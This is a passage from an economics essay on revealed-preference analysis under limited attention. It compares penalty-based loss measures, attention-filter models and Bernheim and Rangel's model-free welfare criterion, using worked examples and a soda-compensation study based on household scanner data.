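Overlooking options also did less harm than one might expect from the second column. At the high level, about 79% of people overlooked at least one lottery, but only 24% overlooked their favourite. A common pattern was to consider every lottery except the fifth, which was the favourite of only about a tenth of people. Inferring preferences as if people had considered every option can therefore work reasonably well even when many have not.

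At the low level, 96% chose their favourite, so an analyst who refused to infer anything from consistent choices would have ignored good evidence.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl had a more direct check in their experiment with Yale students, because the computer decided which products each student could choose. When they predicted the effect of one product's price on demand for another, the average error was 2.5 times as large in conventional models as in the consideration model. But only the computer removed products, so the experiment doesn't measure how much people overlook when nothing is hidden from them.

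### The least inattention and the actual amount

Defenders of the penalty method can reply that it was never meant to estimate how much a person overlooked. As Chen and colleagues define it, the loss is only the least oversight that lets a given utility function explain the choices. The actual amount can be much greater. For Ines, whose true utility is x + 3y, the total overlooked areas are:

| | Overlooked area over both days |
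|---|---|
| Least that any well-behaved function requires | 0 |
| Least that her true utility function requires | 10.5 |
| What she actually overlooked | 72 |

The first number, the index, is zero because some well-behaved function explains her purchases under full consideration. The second counts only the affordable bundles she would have preferred to her purchases. These bundles have an area of 7.5 on day 1 and 3 on day 2. The third is the whole area of both budget sets, since a single bundle has no area.

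This reply works for the index, as long as nobody reports an index of zero as evidence that the person paid attention.

However, the reply doesn't justify inferring preferences from the loss, because the true utility function may require assuming that the decision-maker overlooked more than a false one would. Ines's true function has a loss of 10.5, while the false function min(2x + y, x + 2y) has a loss of zero.

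Comparing losses is more reliable when oversights are haphazard. If a person misses different options each time and picks the best of the rest, then over many choices they tend to pick the options they like more often than the others. Apesteguia and Ballester's result on random mistakes covers many cases of this kind. But if the person follows the same spending rule or searches in the same order every time, more data only makes the wrong ranking look better supported.

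An analyst who suspects such a rule can offer fewer options. Suppose that on day 1 Ines had to choose between (3, 6) and (0, 12). If she considers both, she will take (0, 12) when her utility is x + 3y and (3, 6) when it is xy.

### Allowing for some oversight

When no such test is possible, the analyst can relax the penalty by setting it to zero for some smaller sets too. For example, the analyst could ignore oversights of up to a quarter of a day's budget set, and penalise only the overlooked area beyond that.

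For Ines, a quarter of each budget set is an area of 9. Under her true utility function, the area she must have overlooked each day is smaller than that, so the function's loss is now zero. Every other linear utility function that gives both goods positive weight also has zero loss. The analyst no longer concludes that Ines likes (3, 6) at least as much as (0, 11).

The analyst can still conclude that Ines likes her purchase at least as much as any bundle that cost less than half as much. If she prefers such a bundle, she must have overlooked it and every affordable bundle with more of both goods, and these bundles fill more than a quarter of the budget set.

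This conclusion is correct as long as the affordable bundles she would have preferred fill no more than a quarter of the budget set. She need not have considered the other three-quarters, and in fact considered only one bundle.

However, the analyst also learns less from shoppers who overlook little. With the same allowance, an analyst could no longer rank A and B for the shopper who violated GARP, because each bundle cost more than half the budget on the day the shopper bought the other. On finite menus, a similar allowance for oversights when the person considered at least k options has much the same effect as the minimum-size model.

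Experiments could help the analyst decide how large the allowance should be. Students shown 16 snacks on a screen overlooked about two-thirds of them. If the allowance were two-thirds of the budget set, the analyst could conclude only that a shopper likes a purchase at least as much as bundles costing less than about a fifth of its price.

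## What each approach can say about welfare

Economists infer preferences partly to judge whether a change, such as a tax on soft drinks, would leave someone better or worse off. They usually assume that a person who chooses consistently is better off with what they choose. If the person's choices conflict, an analyst has to trust some of them more than others to call one option better.

### Ranking the shopper's two bundles

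The shopper bought A = (5, 2) on day 1 and B = (3, 4.5) on day 2, and could have afforded either bundle on both days. The Afriat, Varian and Swaps losses all robustly rank B above A, meaning that every well-behaved function with a low enough loss ranks B above A. A function that ranks A at least as high as B is penalised for the saving of 3 that the shopper passed up on day 2. All three losses penalise this more than the saving of 1.5 passed up on day 1, so such functions can't come close to the lowest loss.

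Houtman–Maks ranks neither A nor B above the other, because discarding either purchase breaks the cycle. It does rank some other pairs. For example, (5, 4.5) contains at least as much of each good as both A and B do, so whichever purchase the analyst keeps, (5, 4.5) is at least as good as every bundle the shopper could afford on both days.

We can't rank A and B by assuming an attention filter either, because the shopper could have overlooked B on day 1 or A on day 2 without breaking the rule.

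The three losses that agree on B can give different results if the shopper repeats a purchase. Suppose the shopper buys A at day-1 prices several times and B at day-2 prices once. The table shows which bundle each loss robustly ranks higher, with a dash for neither.

| Number of day-1 purchases | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat | B | B | B | B | B |
| Varian, summed shortfalls | B | – | A | A | A |
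| Swaps | B | B | B | – | A |
| Houtman–Maks | – | A | A | A | A |

For a function that ranks B higher, each purchase of A adds 0.125 to the Varian loss and 0.5625 to the Swaps loss. For a function that ranks A higher, only the single purchase of B adds to the loss, by 0.25 under Varian and 2.25 under Swaps. Afriat's loss depends only on the worst occasion, so repeated purchases never change its ranking.

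The losses also differ on bundles that the shopper never bought. On day 2 the bundle (9, 1) cost 11, and the shopper spent 12. With one purchase on each day, the Varian and Swaps losses robustly rank B above (9, 1), because a function that ranks (9, 1) higher requires a second oversight, on day 2, in addition to the one on day 1. Afriat's loss leaves the two bundles unranked, because explaining day 1 already requires cutting both budgets by at least 12.5%, which makes (9, 1) unaffordable on day 2 without any further penalty.

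### Compensation for drinking less soda

To find out how much the choice of loss matters for real households, Chen and colleagues asked how much more of other drinks a household would need to make up for a 25% cut in soda. They used supermarket scanner data from the market research firm Dunnhumby, covering about 2.6 million purchases by 2,500 US households over two years. They grouped non-alcoholic drinks into soda and everything else, such as fruit juice, and totalled each household's purchases over two-week periods. The final sample had 267 households with 39 to 52 periods each, and only 6% of the households satisfied GARP.

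For each household, they took the bundle from the period with the median amount of soda. They compared it with a healthier bundle that had 25% less soda and some percentage more of other drinks. Two percentages matter:

- The *weak compensation level* is the point at which the analyst can no longer conclude that the household prefers the original bundle. Adequate compensation can't be lower than this.
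- The *strong compensation level* is the point at which the analyst can conclude that the household likes the healthier bundle at least as much. Adequate compensation can't need to be higher than this.

Suppose a household's median bundle is 8 units of soda and 10 of other drinks, bought for 18 when both cost 1 per unit. A healthier bundle with 6 units of soda and 10 of other drinks would have cost 16. Adding 20% more of the other drinks would have raised its cost to 18. With a smaller increase, the healthier bundle would have cost less than the household spent, so choosing the original bundle shows that the household prefers it. The lower bound on the increase in other drinks needed to make up for the lost soda is therefore 20%.

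In another period, soda cost 2, other drinks still cost 1, and the household bought (5, 17) for 27. It could have bought the original bundle for 26, so it prefers (5, 17) to the original. If the healthier bundle has 17 units of other drinks, 70% more than the original, it contains at least as much of everything as (5, 17), so the household must prefer it to the original too. The upper bound is therefore 70%.

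These two purchases are consistent, so any accurate loss gives the same bounds. For the 94% of households that violated GARP, Chen and colleagues used robust preferences, and the bounds could depend on the loss. Under the Varian loss with summed shortfalls, the bounds varied across households as follows:

| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 25th percentile | 5% | 29% |
| Median | 10% | 63% |
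| 75th percentile | 23% | 144% |

The households spent an average of $8.03 on soda and $14.35 on other drinks every two weeks. For a household with average spending, the cut would remove about $2 worth of soda, and the median bounds would correspond to about $1.40 and $9 worth of other drinks, a wide range for anyone designing a policy. When the healthier bundle included 40% more of other drinks, about 40% of households robustly preferred it and about 10% still robustly preferred the original. The purchases didn't reveal which bundle the other half preferred.

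The choice of loss made less difference than one might expect from the width of these bounds. The next table shows the correlation across households between the bounds under each pair of losses.

| | Lower bounds | Upper bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Afriat and Varian | 0.996 | 0.975 |
| Afriat and Houtman–Maks | 0.791 | 0.907 |
| Varian and Houtman–Maks | 0.776 | 0.908 |

Two losses can give different bounds even when the correlation is high, but Chen and colleagues also compared the bounds directly. Varian and Houtman–Maks gave identical bounds for 77% of households. Varian's bounds were narrower, lying inside Houtman–Maks's, for 20%, and the reverse was true for 2%. This is closer agreement than the indices' rank correlation of 0.64 would suggest. A likely reason is that a household with 44 recorded purchases reveals many preferences that don't conflict with any others, and the two losses can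 treat those the same way.

Afriat's loss was the least informative, giving wider bounds than Varian's for 92% of households and wider bounds than Houtman–Maks for 74%. As with (9, 1), this is because one bad purchase weakens the evidence from all the others under Afriat's loss. If a conflict elsewhere in the example household's record reduced the common share to 0.9, the lower bound would fall from 20% to 2%, and these purchases would no longer give any upper bound. Varian's loss can leave both budgets uncut if the conflict doesn't involve them.

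Narrower bounds are more useful only if they are correct, and the study had no data on the households' true preferences to check them against. All three losses are lower for utility functions that require less departure from full rationality. If a household buys drinks by habit, like Ines with her fixed spending rule, all three can give the same wrong answer, so their agreement is weak evidence that any of them is right.

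The sample may also make the losses look more alike than they are. Most of the households that Chen and colleagues excluded bought drinks infrequently or bought little soda, but a few had very poor Varian scores. Households with such poor scores have the most conflicts for the losses to resolve. The comparison also left out the Swaps loss, which comes closest to measuring how many better options a household missed.

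### Deferring to choices without a model

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, define welfare directly in terms of choice, without estimating a utility function. The analyst therefore doesn't need a theory of what the person really wants or why their choices conflict. In their terms, a person *unambiguously chooses* x over y if the person never chooses y when x is available. The analyst then treats x as better than y. If the person sometimes chooses each option when the other is available, the analyst leaves the pair unranked.

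This criterion never overrules a choice. Whatever someone picks from a menu counts as one of the best options on it, because nothing else on the menu can be unambiguously chosen over it. Bernheim and Rangel prove that any other criterion with this property ranks fewer pairs of options.

They also prove that the criterion can't produce a cycle if the analyst has a choice from every finite menu. Suppose someone unambiguously chose pasta over curry, curry over soup and soup over pasta. On a menu with all three, pasta would rule out curry, curry would rule out soup, and soup would rule out pasta. But the person must choose something, so the cycle is impossible.

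One of their examples draws on an experiment by Iyengar and Lepper. A person takes strawberry jam when there is only one other flavour, but takes nothing when there are thirty. One could argue that taking nothing is best, since the person does that when every flavour is available, or that the person likes strawberry best but finds thirty flavours too many to deal with. The criterion allows both answers and provides no way to choose between them.

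The next table applies three approaches to the shopper and the two canteen customers, Mara and Theo, assuming each customer chooses once from every menu.

| | Shopper | Mara | Theo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps loss | B above A | Pasta, then curry, then soup | Pasta above curry |
| Attention filter | No ranking of A and B | Pasta above curry | Soup above pasta and curry |
| Unambiguous choice | No ranking of A and B | Pasta above curry, and curry above soup | Pasta above curry |

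The last row doesn't rank pasta above soup for Mara, because she chose soup when those were the only two dishes and unambiguous choice need not be transitive.

Mara never chose soup when curry was available, so the criterion ranks curry above soup. The attention filter does not rank the two, because she may have overlooked the soup.

### A supermarket that hides the better product

Masatlioglu and colleagues give an example in which this kind of oversight makes the model-free criterion wrong. A supermarket sells four products, w, x, y and z, and a customer likes them in that order, with w the best. She visits only the first of the shop's two aisles and buys the best product there. The supermarket stocks the aisles as follows:

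- Each aisle holds at most two products, and the shop fills the first aisle first.
- The boxes of x and z are too big to share an aisle.
- The shop always puts y and z in the first aisle when it has them.
- The shop puts w in the first aisle only if there is still room after it has placed everything else.

| In stock | First aisle | Her choice |
|---|---|---|
| w, x, y, z | y, z | y |
| w, x, y | x, y | x |
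| w, x | w, x | w |
| x, z | z | z |

When z is in stock, x is always in the second aisle, so the shopper never buys x. She therefore unambiguously chooses z over x, although she prefers x.

Her attention follows a filter, because taking a product out of the second aisle doesn't change what is in the first. An analyst who assumes this will correctly infer her preference between x and z. When z sells out of the full range, she switches from y to x, so she must have considered z and preferred y to it. When y then sells out too, she switches from x to w, so she prefers x to y, and therefore x to z.

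The penalty method fails here as well. If she chooses once from each of the 11 menus with at least two products, the Swaps index selects the ranking y, w, z, x, which scores 4, over her true ranking, which scores 6. Because the shop hides x in the same way every time, the smallest amount of oversight that could explain her choices is a poor guide to what she missed.

The example depends on that regularity. If the shop sometimes put x in the first aisle when z was in stock, she would sometimes buy x, and the criterion would leave the two products unranked instead of ranking them wrongly. But such regularity is quite plausible in real markets. For instance, a website might always show one seller's product above a competitor's.

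Bernheim and Rangel propose that analysts disregard choices in which the person misperceived the available options. Analysts would identify those choices from other evidence, such as tests of what the person knew or findings from psychology and neuroscience. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of American visitors to Britain who step into the road after looking only to the left. An analyst shouldn't conclude that these visitors want to walk into traffic, but should infer their preferences from choices they make when they have noticed the traffic.

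Store cameras could show that the supermarket customer never enters the second aisle. The analyst would then keep only the menus that fit in the first aisle, which are every pair except that of x and z. From these pairs the customer chooses w over each of the others, x over y, and y over z, which gives her true ranking. These choices contain no cycle, but Bernheim and Rangel's guarantee against cycles doesn't cover them, because it requires a choice from every finite menu.

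Both approaches therefore need information beyond the customer's choices. For Bernheim and Rangel's approach, the analyst needs to know when the customer missed something. For Masatlioglu and colleagues' approach, the analyst needs to know that her attention follows a filter. The second requirement can be easier to meet, since an analyst could learn the shop's stocking rules without watching the customer. But if the analyst assumes the filter without such evidence and the assumption is wrong, the ranking may be wrong too.

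### Rankings that depend on an untested model

Choice data often can't test that assumption. Carpentiere and Petralia (2025), in *Limited attention and models of choice*, note that an attention filter can explain every possible pattern of choices among three options. With four options, it can explain 324 of 864 patterns, counting patterns that differ only in the options' names as one. So no choices Theo made among three dishes could have contradicted the attention filter. Yet assuming an attention filter implies that soup is his favourite, while assuming a competition filter implies that it is the dish he likes least.

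Different models can lead to the same ranking. Carpentiere and Petralia compare two models. In one, a person eliminates options by one criterion and then picks the best of the rest. In the other, a person considers only the options that take the least effort to consider. They prove that the two models explain exactly the same choices and are compatible with the same preferences. Under either model, Mara likes soup best, then pasta, then curry, so an analyst could be confident of the ranking without knowing which model describes her.

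It may be less clear that Mara's ranking measures her welfare. If she eliminates soup because it is bad for her health, she may not want anyone to serve it to her just because it tops her ranking. Masatlioglu and colleagues accept that inattention can partly reflect what a person wants, but argue that a policymaker who wants to account for this needs a more specific view of how the person's consideration sets form.

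Several economists think models are worth these risks. Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Welfare economics and bounded rationality*, argue for basing welfare judgements on a model of how people choose, while discussing problems with doing so. Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, study people whose preferences seem to vary with circumstances that don't affect what they receive. Rubinstein and Salant assume that some cognitive process, such as satisficing, distorts a single underlying ranking, and they infer that ranking from the observed ones.

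The two approaches can agree about a satisficer. If the order on the shelf varies, the cereal shopper sometimes buys oats and sometimes muesli, but never bran when either is available. Unambiguous choice ranks both above bran and leaves oats and muesli unranked. An analyst who knows that the shopper is satisficing can't rank those two either, because the shopper's choices show only which cereals are good enough.

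A more common complaint is that the model-free criterion ranks too few options. Freer and Nosratabadi (2023), in *Revealed Preference Analysis Under Limited Attention*, call it a coarse measure of welfare. A single mistake can remove a ranking. If someone chooses pasta over soup a hundred times and picks soup once by accident, the criterion no longer ranks the two. Collecting more choices can only remove rankings that earlier choices supported.

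Bernheim and Rangel consider judging welfare by what a person usually chooses and ignoring rare exceptions. The Swaps and Houtman–Maks losses work in much the same way, since an option that someone chooses often tends to rank higher. Bernheim and Rangel see two problems with this. First, there are many ways to count how often a person chooses something. This can matter, as in the table of repeated purchases, where buying A a few more times reverses the ranking under the Varian and Swaps losses but not under Afriat's. Second, people may choose best in a situation that rarely occurs. If Theo checks the separate soup board only when the full menu is available, his one choice from that menu is better evidence about soup than all his choices from pairs.

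In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object that many model-based approaches treat a person as a rational agent inside a psychological shell, which sometimes keeps the agent from getting what it wants. These models take the agent's rationality for granted and use psychology only to explain mistakes. Consideration-set models fit this description closely, because they assume a stable ranking and attribute every choice that conflicts with it to inattention.

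We can't tell from the shopper's two purchases whether such a ranking exists. If the shopper wanted A on day 1 and B on day 2, neither bundle is better on both days. Bernheim and Rangel's criterion would correctly leave A and B unranked, while the Afriat, Varian and Swaps losses would still rank B above A.
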